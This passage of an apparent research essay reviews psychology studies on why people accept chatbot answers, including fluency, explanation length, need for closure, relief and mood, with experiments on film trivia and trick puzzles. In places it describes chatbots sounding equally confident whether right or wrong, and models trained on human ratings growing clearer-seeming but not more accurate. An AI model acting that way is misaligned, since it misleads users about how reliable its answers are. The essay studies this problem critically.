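Nearly all of this research is about answers that people came up with themselves. People reading a chatbot's answer can't judge it by how easily it came to mind, unless they had already thought of the same answer, so they may judge it by how easily it reads. They don't get stuck anywhere in a clear explanation, and may conclude that the problem was simple or that the answer must be sound.

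The closest laboratory evidence comes from an experiment by Topolinski and Reber, which Ackerman and Thompson describe. Participants saw a scrambled word, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether it was correct. They accepted both right and wrong solutions more often when these appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when they appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds. Such tiny differences in timing aren't evidence of a solution's quality, so something about the ease of the experience must have influenced the judgment. But a solution to a scrambled word is far shorter than a typical chatbot answer, and people can read it without following an argument.

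Research on legibility suggests more caution. In a chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), Ackerman and Thompson report that when the text of a reasoning problem is hard to read, people don't judge the problem to be harder, and it isn't harder for them. Thompson and colleagues' *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (2013) adds that hard-to-read text generally leads people to do more processing, but that this may improve accuracy only among the most able. So people can slow down over hard-to-read text without feeling any less right, which suggests that ease of reading doesn't simply stand in for ease of solving. But these experiments made the question harder to read, whereas a chatbot makes the answer easier to follow, and a well-organised explanation may affect people in ways that a legible typeface doesn't.

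People reading someone else's answer can also judge it by how sure the other party sounds, a cue that people working alone lack. Richardson and Ball (2024), in *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, argue that Ackerman and Thompson's framework covers individuals and needs extending to people who reason together. Team members monitor each other's thinking as well as their own, and words such as "maybe" and "possibly" can reveal a colleague's uncertainty. Chatbot users may read a chatbot's wording in the same way. This often works with a colleague, because people tend to hedge when they are unsure, but it fails with a chatbot that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

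### The length and tone of AI text

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to judge how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

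Tone can therefore mislead people or inform them, depending on whether it varies with accuracy. The effect of length is harder to interpret. Ackerman and Thompson discuss evidence that people keep gathering information after it has stopped being useful, and suggest that more information may raise confidence whether or not it helps. A long explanation could raise confidence in the same way. But people may also have learned that someone who can explain an answer at length usually knows the subject. In that case, they are applying a reasonable inference about human writers to AI answers, where it no longer holds. Confidence ratings can't distinguish these two explanations, because both predict that longer answers will raise confidence.

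*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, so at least some of them read closely enough to notice. This resembles Thompson's finding that conflicting information makes an answer feel less right. The overall increase in reliance also fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that a full conversation persuaded people more than a bare answer did.

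Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when plausible text replaces evaluation, the result is "Epistemia", which they describe as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A search engine returns several documents and leaves the user to compare them, whereas a chatbot combines its material into one fluent answer. If two websites give different dates for a bridge, the reader has a reason to doubt both, but a chatbot answer with only one date removes that reason, even if its sources disagree.

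Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue this but did not test it on users. In much of their paper, they also defend the contested view that language models only continue patterns in text and form no beliefs about the world. Their point about users doesn't depend on that view, because a person who accepts an answer unread or unexamined has not judged it, however good the model is.

### When a sense of understanding ends inquiry

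In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), J. D. Trout argued that people treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, although bad explanations can produce the feeling and good ones can fail to. He attributed the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning something, that one knew it all along. People who read a chatbot's solution may likewise believe they could have found it themselves, and so mistake following it for checking it.

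Nobody can investigate every question indefinitely, so people need some signal that they have done enough. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that a feeling of clarity often serves as that signal. He considers this a sensible shortcut, but worries that others can exploit it by producing the feeling without the understanding, so that people stop inquiring too early. One of his examples is the conspiracy theory, which seems to make sense of a confusing world all at once. Another is the simple numerical measures that institutions use, which can make a complicated matter look settled.

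Nguyen argues that people have trouble noticing this error themselves because the false clarity that further inquiry might expose is also what persuaded them to stop inquiring. A chatbot could cause this error without anyone intending to manipulate the user. If developers train a model on people's ratings, and people prefer answers that seem clear, its answers may come to seem clearer even on questions where they haven't become more accurate.

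The main reply is that ease and clarity are often good evidence that an answer is right. Easy problems tend to produce quick answers, and Stewart's students felt surer after correct answers than after wrong ones in both experiments. Even people who fall for a trick question may have some sense that something is wrong. Białek (2023), in *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, describes research in which people were slower and less confident on questions with a tempting wrong answer than on similar questions where the tempting answer was right. People who ignored these signals altogether would have to check everything or check at random.

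Trout and Nguyen could accept all of this, because neither's argument depends on the feeling being wrong most of the time. The dispute is about when to rely on it. Ackerman and Thompson hold that such feelings are only as reliable as the cues behind them, and some cues are poor. For example, people judge the scrambled word HIWEN to be easier to unscramble than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but HIWEN is harder. According to their chapter, the correlation between confidence and accuracy may even be zero on difficult reasoning tasks.

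The feeling of ease that helps people judge their own answers may also fail when they judge a chatbot's. When people solve a problem themselves, ease often reflects what they know. When they read an answer, it also reflects how well the text is written, and a chatbot can write equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. A reader who feels equally sure of all its answers may usually be right, but the feeling doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

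## Does the wish to be done with a question favour the AI's answer?

People also stop when they don't feel sure. Dev, who typed the chatbot's "10 cents", suspected a trick but wanted to finish. He may have found thinking about the puzzle unpleasant, in which case any way of stopping would have done. Or he may have disliked leaving the question open, in which case he needed an answer. The chatbot's answer satisfies both wishes, so an experimenter who sees Dev accept it can't tell which he had. If people are free to leave a question blank, someone who only wants to avoid effort can skip it, but someone who wants an answer still has a reason to take the chatbot's.

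### Is thinking unpleasant?

Psychologists and economists often assume that people avoid mental effort unless the result seems worth it. They have mostly inferred this from people's choices, without asking how the effort felt. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies in which 4,670 people completed a short questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, after a task. In one item they rated how hard they had to work, and in another how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they were.

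David and colleagues compared average effort and frustration ratings, on scales of about 100 points, for 358 tasks ranging from categorising sounds to flying a simulator and operating on patients. Tasks that took more effort tended to be more frustrating, with frustration 0.85 points higher for every extra point of effort. They tested 15 characteristics of the tasks and the people, including education, work experience and whether the task gave feedback, and only one made a significant difference: the link was weaker in studies from Asia. The typical task was not very frustrating, with an average rating of 34.6.

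David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. They acknowledge that their data are observational, so something else about the tasks could have raised both ratings, although adjusting for ten task characteristics made little difference. They argue that millions of people play chess even though it takes mental effort because its rewards outweigh the effort.

In a published reply, *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) call the conclusion premature. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people do for its own sake, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less bad feeling. A keen chess player can think intensely and enjoy it, whereas someone who keeps failing to complete a badly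 designed form will report both hard work and annoyance.

This objection matters less for chatbot users who didn't choose their task, such as a student with set homework. For them, checking an answer is probably a chore, and an irritating one if the work already looks finished. But the frustration item combines feeling insecure with feeling annoyed, so it can't separate a dislike of effort from a dislike of not knowing. A dislike of effort would favour whatever is least work, which may be no answer at all rather than the AI's answer.

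### Seizing and freezing

Disliking open questions is part of what psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) defines this need as a "desire for definite knowledge on some issue" and calls it nonspecific, because the person wants an answer but not any particular one. A patient who would rather hear bad news about a lump than wait another week wants closure, while a patient who hopes to hear that the lump is harmless wants a specific answer. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others, but situations can bring it on in anyone.

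Kruglanski and Webster derive two tendencies from the need for closure. Urgency makes people want closure as soon as possible, so they seize on an early answer. Permanence makes them want closure to last, so they freeze on the answer they have. A chatbot suits someone ready to seize because it gives a definite answer within seconds. Freezing would then discourage the person from checking that answer, even when checking takes almost no effort. Looking up the year a bridge opened is easy, but the person might find a different date and have an open question again.

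The same theory suggests that a strong need for closure can also work against the AI's answer, because someone who already has an answer when they open the chat may stick to it and resist the chatbot's. The need for closure should therefore favour the AI mainly on questions where people have no answer of their own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, described a related way of stopping in his August 2007 essay "Semantic Stopsigns". *Seq Rerun Semantic Stopsigns*, a later discussion page, summarises semantic stopsigns as words that explain nothing but signal people to stop asking questions. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man answers every hard question about governing new technology with "Liberal democracy!" and never asks how well democracies have handled such problems before. Yudkowsky held that a word becomes a stopsign only when a person fails to consider the obvious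 next question.

He offered examples but no data, and most of the examples involved people defending a religion or a political loyalty. Few people have that kind of stake in a question about bridges. But his test is easy to apply to a chatbot. After it gives a date, the obvious next question is how it could know. Someone who never considers that question may have stopped without feeling that they understood anything, and so without the false clarity that worried Nguyen.

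### Six questions about films

To test whether an available answer makes people less willing to leave a question open, researchers have to let them decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure this willingness. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that did, with 3,132 people recruited online. Four were preregistered, and the other was a direct replication.

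Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo* and the animal on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. In every experiment, they randomly assigned participants to answer with or without AI advice. Participants could decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box empty. A hedged guess, such as "green?", counted as an answer.

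The advice came from a model called Step 3.5 Flash, whose name participants never saw. In the first experiment they could query it live, but about one request in ten failed, so the later experiments showed one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. According to one of these, the turtle is grey and "often referred to as the Grey Turtle". That remark is not evidence, but it might have satisfied a reader who wondered how the AI knew.

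In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent among people who could consult it. In the replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The effect didn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI. In the last experiment, its answer appeared automatically beside each question, and where no money was at stake, people who saw it declined 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent among people without it.

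A dislike of effort does not easily explain these results. In the first four experiments, people with the AI could have left the answer box empty, which would have taken less effort than requesting advice, reading it and typing an answer. Yet in the two experiments for which Marcoccia and colleagues report the number of requests, people with no money at stake asked for advice on more than five of the six questions. They apparently wanted to give an answer, but not necessarily because they disliked leaving a question open. Some may have wanted to be good participants, since a blank box can look lazy in a paid quiz and a button offering advice can look like an invitation to use it.

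### What the AI replaced

In the last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues also varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. When it did, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants. Those with money at stake saw a reminder before every question. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the sum of the other two columns.

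| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money at stake** | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| **AI available, money at stake** | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Without money at stake, right answers fell by about 17 percentage points when people had the AI. If it had only filled gaps, wrong answers would have replaced blanks and the share of right answers would not have changed. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people gave up answers they knew or could have reached. Another possibility is that some people without the AI looked things up elsewhere, while people with it felt no need to. The researchers did not record whether participants used other sources.

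People with the AI seem mostly to have copied its answers. Two of the 18 stored answers contained something the researchers' marking scheme accepted: the turtle's colour (green) and the main colour of a football team's uniform (white, though with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between about 6 and 11 per cent, depending on how they worded the uniform answer. When no money was at stake, people with the stored answers scored between 7 and 10.5 per cent in all three experiments.

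Money helped a little. In the fourth experiment, it raised the share of questions people declined by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it. People also asked for advice on fewer questions, 4.53 instead of 5.27, and gave more right answers when they had the AI. In the third experiment, where participants read the payment rule only once, money had no significant effect on declining. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken this effect, but found no sign that it did in any of the three experiments.

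Under the payment rule, people with the AI in the fourth experiment would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. Someone who left all six boxes empty would have lost nothing.

### Did people simply believe the AI?

In their film study, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong, to rule out sensible delegation. The AI was nearly always wrong, and people with access to it did much worse than people without. Their reliance on it therefore can't be defended in the way it can in Shaw and Nave's study, where following the chatbot left participants slightly better off.

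But delegation can be sensible even when the results are bad, if the person had good reason to expect better. Marcoccia and colleagues don't report warning anyone that the advice was poor. When they put the same questions to three better-known models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect the tool beside the question to get the colour of a turtle right. On this rival explanation, people stopped saying "I don't know" because they treated the AI's answer as information and thought they now knew.

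The confidence ratings support this explanation. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Since a right answer earned as much as a wrong one cost, people could expect to gain money by answering whenever they had a better than even chance of being right. If people with the AI had really had a 73.5 per cent chance of being right, they could have expected to gain almost 5 cents per question. Their decision to answer was therefore reasonable given their confidence, but they were too confident.

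People who took an answer just to be done with the question would presumably have felt less sure of it. This isn't conclusive, because participants rated their confidence after answering, and someone who has stopped considering alternatives may feel surer of an answer than when they chose it. Still, the simpler explanation for the high confidence is that participants believed their answers.

The people without the AI are harder to explain as careful judges of information. With money at stake, they declined only 21 per cent of the questions, although their average confidence was 37.7. Even if they rated every declined question at zero, their average for the rest would be about 48. At least some of them must have given answers they thought more likely wrong than right, at a cost to themselves. They may not have meant their ratings as exact probabilities, and 10 cents is not much to lose. But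 they seem to have preferred giving some answer even without an AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues find the deference striking because people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. That comparison seems less informative for these questions because many people may have had no view of their own. In most of the experiments, about a third or more of the replies without AI were blanks or admissions of ignorance. The lost right answers are better evidence that people deferred too much, since at least some people with the AI could have answered correctly on their own.

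The researchers do not settle on an explanation. They suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit, or that fluent text may remove the signal that would otherwise make people pause. An experimenter could separate trust from the other two explanations by showing the same answers and telling participants that the tool is wrong nine times in ten. People who wanted information should then go back to declining, while people who wanted to be done with the question might still accept the AI's answer.

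The experiments have other limits. Step 3.5 Flash did worse on these questions than the better-known models, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop declining to the same extent when an AI is usually right. The questions were trivial. People may take more care over the dose of a medicine than over a cartoon turtle, although they may also want the matter settled much more. The researchers measured confidence in one experiment but no other feelings, and they never asked participants whether an unanswered question bothered them.

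### People who want closure and people in a hurry

If the wish for closure matters in addition to belief, people with a stronger wish should follow a chatbot more readily. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave measured participants' need for closure with a 15-item questionnaire. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation above the average had about twice the odds of adopting its answer (an odds ratio of 2.11, p = 0.036). But people who scored higher did not consult it more often, and the need for closure had no clear relationship with accuracy.

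This pattern could fit the theory. With these trick puzzles, a person who wants closure may seize on their own first thought and see no reason to open the chat. Once they open it, they may want the matter to end there. However, the evidence is weak. The odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.05, which is almost no effect, to 4.25. Shaw and Nave tested the questionnaire against three outcomes, and with three independent tests there is about a one in ten chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. They did not use the questionnaire in their later experiments, so they could not check whether the result held up. Trust in AI was a stronger and more consistent predictor of following the chatbot, as one would expect if people mainly treat its answers as information.

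A deadline can make people want to be done with a question. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people as long as they liked.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Opened the chat** | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| **Followed a right answer after opening it** | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| **Followed a wrong answer after opening it** | 74.6% | 72.3% |
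| **Solved a puzzle without the chatbot** | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Hurried people did not follow the chatbot more often, which counts against the idea that they seized on whatever it gave them. Some may have meant to follow it but run out of time, since half a minute is short for asking a question, reading the reply and typing an answer. Relying on the chatbot could still help under a deadline. People who used it at least twice got 71.3 per cent of the puzzles right when it was right, while people who used it once or never got 34.0 per cent right overall. When it was wrong, the frequent users got 12.1 per cent right.

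Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender. Across all three experiments combined, a deadline roughly tripled the odds that people who had consulted a wrong chatbot would surrender rather than offload (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044, plausible range 1.03 to 9.88). But people counted as offloading only if they solved the puzzle, and under time pressure their share fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent. The share who rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. By subtraction, the share who followed the wrong answer rose by only about 4 points, to 80 per cent. The deadline seems to have done more to stop people finding the right answer than to make them accept the chatbot's.

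## Does relief make people less careful?

People feel relief when something unpleasant ends or a harm they feared doesn't happen. Someone who wants to be done with a question may feel relieved when a chatbot answers it. Because the relief comes with the answer, it could affect whether they check the answer and how soon they turn to the chatbot the next time they don't know something.

### Finishing a task and escaping one

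Psychologists have studied relief little. Sweeny and Vohs (2012), in *On Near Misses and Completed Tasks*, distinguished two kinds. Task-completion relief comes when something unpleasant ends, and near-miss relief comes when people narrowly avoid it. When Sweeny and Vohs asked 91 people for an example of relief from their own lives, 56 per cent described a near miss and the rest something unpleasant that had ended.

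Sweeny and Vohs told 79 students to sing a corny ballad into a recorder in front of the experimenter. Some students sang it, which was meant to produce task-completion relief. Others listened to the song to prepare and then learned that the recorder was broken, which was meant to produce near-miss relief. In a pilot study, people in these two situations felt about equally relieved (3.16 and 3.10 on a five-point scale), and more relieved than people who had never expected to sing (2.48). But the students who didn't have to sing thought more about how things could have turned out differently, averaging 4.24 out of 7 compared with 3.00 among those who sang. Sweeny and Vohs suggest that near-miss relief leads people to plan how to avoid such situations, while task-completion relief makes them more willing to go through something similar again.

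A chatbot's answer probably brings mostly task-completion relief, because it ends the unpleasantness of not knowing. If so, people may think little about what could have gone wrong, and such thoughts might have led them to check. However, a student who expected to spend the evening on an essay and gets one in seconds is more like the students who escaped singing. Sweeny and Vohs also expect task-completion relief to encourage perseverance, which seems at odds with carelessness. But their students finished the task themselves, whereas someone who finishes by asking a chatbot may learn to ask instead of persevering.

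Deutsch, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *How absent negativity relates to affect and motivation*, point out that people can be more certain that something unpleasant has stopped than that a feared harm won't come. A patient can feel an anaesthetic stop a toothache, but a patient given an anaesthetic before drilling may worry until the drilling is over. Not knowing what year a bridge opened is like the toothache, because the discomfort stops when a date appears, even if the date is wrong. Asking whether a lump is harmless is more like waiting for the drill, because some fear may remain after a reassuring answer.

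Deutsch and colleagues also cite the psychologist Charles Carver, who suggested relief signals that a person can stop paying attention to a threat and turn to other goals. Carver meant this to apply only once the threat has gone, but a chatbot's answer can end the discomfort while the risk of being wrong remains.

In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver report experiments on "coasting", in which people put less effort into a goal after unexpectedly fast progress. They found that good feelings were part of the cause. Someone who gets an AI answer in seconds might also coast and skip the check. But the experiments concerned good feelings in general rather than relief specifically, and regular chatbot users may no longer find the speed unexpected.

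### A fright that turns out to be nothing

The best-known evidence that relief makes people less careful comes from four field experiments and one laboratory experiment in Poland. For *“Fear-Then-Relief” Procedure for Producing Compliance*, Dolinski and Nawrat (1998) frightened people, suddenly removed the cause of their fear and then made a request.

In one experiment, researchers put leaflets that looked like police tickets under the windscreen wipers of illegally parked cars. The leaflets were actually advertisements for a hair-growth product or appeals for blood donors. On other cars, the researchers taped the leaflet to the door, where the police never put tickets, or left nothing. Someone posing as a student then asked each driver to fill in a questionnaire about traffic. Of the drivers who had found a leaflet under the wiper, 62 out of 100 agreed, compared with 37 out of 100 who had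 found one on the door and 18 out of 50 who had found nothing (Dolinski, 2016, *Techniques of Social Influence*).

Another of the experiments came closer to measuring checking, because the researchers recorded whether people asked questions. The participants were jaywalkers, some of whom heard a police whistle, turned round and saw no police officer. A collector then asked every participant for money, giving no reason, an empty reason (that they had to collect as much money as possible) or a real one (that the money was for a holiday camp for children with mental disabilities).

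| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave without asking anything, after a whistle** | 38.7% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| **Gave without asking anything, no whistle** | 11.3% | 15.1% | 58.5% |
| **Asked for more information, after a whistle** | 20% | 8% | not reported |
| **Asked for more information, no whistle** | 49% | 57% | not reported |

After the whistle, an empty reason worked about as well as a real one. Relieved people asked fewer questions partly because more of them gave at once, without asking anything. But even among people who didn't give at once, only about a third of the relieved ones asked for more information, compared with 55 to 67 per cent of those who had heard no whistle. The relieved people seem to have examined the request less closely.

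Fear alone doesn't explain this. In the laboratory experiment, one group of high school students expected a mild electric shock for each mistake in a learning task. A second group expected the same until they heard that they would throw darts instead, and a third expected darts from the start. While the students waited, a young woman asked each of them to help with a charity project for an orphanage. *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) reports that the relieved students were the most willing to help, and that those still expecting shocks agreed less often than those who had never expected any.

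This result also makes guilt a less likely explanation, because the students waiting for shocks had done nothing wrong. A jaywalker who hears a whistle, by contrast, may feel guilty, and Dolinski's book describes several experiments in which guilty people agreed to more requests.

### Explaining the compliance

In Dolinski's explanation, each emotion prepares people for a particular kind of action. Fear makes them stop what they are doing and watch for danger, or run away. When the danger suddenly disappears, that response no longer fits, and they need a moment to settle on another. During that moment they act out of habit, and many people habitually agree to a small, polite request.

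If relief makes people less careful, making them think should remove the effect. Dolinski's review describes a 2002 test in which a man pretending to be blind grabbed shoppers by the shoulder as they left a mall. When he only apologised, 53 per cent of them then agreed to fill in a questionnaire for someone else, compared with 30 per cent of shoppers who hadn't met him. When he also asked how long it was until a certain time, which they had to work out, 30 per cent agreed.

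The effect also seems to be brief. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss* summarises a driving-simulator experiment by Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska. In a simulated town, drivers who had just avoided a collision were almost three times as likely to crash at a second hazard five seconds later as drivers who met only the second hazard. Out of town, a near miss made no such difference. According to the summary, thinking gets worse two or three seconds after the danger ends, stays impaired for five to ten seconds, and recovers over the next 20 to 30. Many people probably decide within that time whether to check a chatbot's answer, but the effect would be gone by the time a student hands in an essay the next day.

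Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017), in *Mindlessly Polite*, tested the effect in Germany with a different method. In their first experiment, 79 library visitors took a short quiz with either easy or difficult questions. Some then learned that the quiz paid for wrong answers, so those who had done badly won money and those who had done well did not. On the way to another room, participants met someone with a petition demanding that students be free to choose their own transport to university, a freedom they already had. Of those surprised by the payment rule, 28 out of 40 signed, compared with 17 out of 39 of the rest. In the second experiment, the figures were 10 out of 19 and 4 out of 21. In both experiments, the surprised participants raised fewer doubts about the petition and remembered less about it afterwards. The samples were small, and the difference in doubts was significant only on a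 one-sided test, which is more lenient.

Good and bad surprises had similar effects: 14 of 21 people signed after an unexpected win, and 14 of 19 signed after an unexpected loss. In an earlier telephone study by Nawrat and Dolinski, people who heard that they would get a refund, and then that this was a mistake, were also more likely to follow a pointless instruction to move the receiver to their other ear. Kaczmarek and Steffens therefore suggest that overturned expectations distract people, whatever emotion follows. If they are right, relief itself doesn't make people careless, and a chatbot's answer that arrives as expected should have no such effect.

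In *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017) suggest another explanation, which is that a sudden change of emotion leaves people uncertain and agreeing to a request is a way to end the uncertainty. In their experiment with 120 students, a woman asked some of them whether they had lost a wallet, which sent them searching their pockets, and then asked for help with a university celebration. The scare increased the hours offered only among students with a high need for closure. The corresponding difference in how many agreed to help at all was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not measure uncertainty directly.

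Apart from the driving study, these experiments tested whether people agree to a stranger's request after a surprise unrelated to the request. None tested whether people believe a claim. The results make it plausible that a sudden change of feeling briefly reduces scrutiny, but a chatbot user's relief usually comes from the answer itself, often without any fright beforehand.

### How relief could become a habit

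Relief might also change behaviour more slowly, through learning. When an action ends something unpleasant, people become more likely to repeat it, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Applied to chatbots, the hypothesis has four steps:

1. A person doesn't know something and finds the uncertainty unpleasant.
2. They ask a chatbot, and its answer removes the uncertainty.
3. The relief makes them more likely to ask a chatbot next time.
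4. Checking could bring the uncertainty back, so they keep the relief by stopping, and become more likely to stop next time too.

The last step is the most doubtful. Relief comes as soon as the person reads the answer, before they have decided whether to check it, so it most directly rewards asking. It can reward stopping without checking only if the person expects checking to feel worse. But checking can also bring relief when it confirms the answer. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often check things repeatedly because each check briefly makes them feel better.

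Clinicians have begun to describe a similar pattern with AI. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, a theoretical paper, argues that chatbots may strengthen the cycle of distress, reassurance and relief because they are always available and easy to use. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, presents the case of Ashton, who asked AI about marks that worried him. Its answers brought relief that soon faded, and the relief seems to have led him to keep asking. Asking the same kind of system again adds little outside evidence, so people can seek reassurance constantly while verifying very little.

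Relief may also affect which answer people stop at. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* includes an invented scenario in which a woman who has finished treatment keeps rewording her question about a pain until the AI reassures her. If real patients do this, they accept comforting answers with less scrutiny than alarming ones.

Surveys can't yet show whether relief creates such habits. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that more anxious students tended to be more dependent on chatbots. Relief could have made them dependent, but students who were already anxious may have turned to chatbots more often. The students answered the survey only once, so the results can't separate these possibilities.

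### Worry and high stakes

If relief rewards people for stopping once they have an answer, we would expect them to check less after harder or more worrying questions, because the answer removes more discomfort. We would also expect them to check less as they use a chatbot more, even if they never learn how accurate it is, and to check firm answers less than hedged ones, which leave some uncertainty. But each pattern could have another cause. Answers to hard questions are often harder to check, people may take a long period without visible mistakes as a sign of accuracy, and a hedge can be a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

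People's own accounts seem to contradict the prediction about worrying questions. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of roughly 1,000 people, 38.9 per cent said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers. They may check less often than they say. High stakes also give people a good reason to check, which could outweigh any effect of relief. Someone might check the dose of a medicine more often than the date a bridge was built, but still less often than if the answer about the dose hadn't been such a relief. To test this, researchers would have to vary how worried people feel while keeping the stakes the same.

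### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured how relieved people felt after an AI answer and whether they then checked it. One of the closest is *The Decision to Verify* (2026), in which 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while working with a chatbot. Some participants with high trust in chatbots checked nothing, or asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. *The Decision to Verify* attributes this to misplaced trust, but relief could produce the same behaviour.

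A better test could use Sweeny and Vohs's singing task to produce relief. Everyone would see the same chatbot answer to the same question, with a reliable source one click away and the same payment for being right. Two groups would expect to sing afterwards. When the answer appeared, one of them would learn that the recorder was broken and they no longer had to sing, while the other would still expect to. A third group would never expect to sing. If relief makes people careless, the group excused from singing should open the source less often than the other two. The experimenters could also promise a fourth group a bonus and cancel it when the answer appeared. If that group also checked less, surprise would be a better explanation than relief.

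The experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall in checking from 40 to 30 per cent. The experimenters should ask only some participants how relieved they feel, because the question could make people think again, as the sum did outside the mall.

That design would test relief from an outside source, but to test the learning hypothesis, the relief has to come from the answer. Experimenters could make not knowing more uncomfortable for some people, perhaps by telling them that most people find the questions easy, and then give everyone the same 30 answers without feedback. Because that remark might also lower people's self-confidence, the experimenters would have to measure it as well as discomfort. The hypothesis predicts that people whose discomfort falls most when they see the answers will check less and less as the questions go on.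 If they check more instead, relief may be rewarding the search for reassurance, as it seems to have done for Ashton.

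## Do the moods people bring to a task change their reliance on machines?

Relief comes with an answer, but people are often already in a good or bad mood when they ask. A student may ask a chatbot what year a bridge opened just after passing a driving test or arguing with a flatmate. Either event could affect whether the student checks the date, even though neither has anything to do with the bridge.

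The mood could change how much the student trusts the chatbot, whether they rely on the date, or whether they check it first. Skitka's flight-aid experiment showed that these don't always change together. Researchers who study mood and machines have measured trust most often and checking least.

### How a mood could influence a judgment

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in the 1980s that people use their mood as information. People often judge something by how they feel about it instead of weighing everything they know about it, and they can't always tell whether it caused the feeling or they already felt that way. The student who has just passed the test may feel good while reading the chatbot's answer and take that as a sign that the answer is sound. According to the theory, the mood will lose its influence once the student realises where it came from.

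Schwarz later claimed that mood also affects how carefully people think. A bad mood suggests that something is wrong, so people attend to details, while a good mood suggests that all is well, so they fall back on routine. A happy person might therefore check less without trusting the machine any more than usual.

Joseph Forgas proposed the affect infusion model (1995) to predict when moods will affect people's judgments. Moods should matter little when people recall an opinion they already hold or look for support for a conclusion they want. They should matter more when people take a shortcut, such as asking themselves how they feel, or when they build a judgment from scratch. Building a judgment draws on memories and associations, and a good mood brings more favourable ones to mind. So thinking at length doesn't protect people from their moods, and it may give moods more influence on open-ended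 questions.

Moods should affect trust most when a machine is unfamiliar, because the user has to form an opinion of it. Someone who has used the same chatbot for two years can probably recall an opinion instead. *Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which mood affected trust in an automated system most at the start, and the effect faded with use.

Research on trust between people supports the same conclusion. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which happy people trusted a stranger more than sad people did, and sad people more than angry ones. When they knew the other person, their emotions made no significant difference. *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator* (Kalker, 2020) lists several experiments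 in which emotions unrelated to a decision changed how much advice people took. But the advisers in this research were human, or participants thought they were.

### Happiness and an X-ray screener

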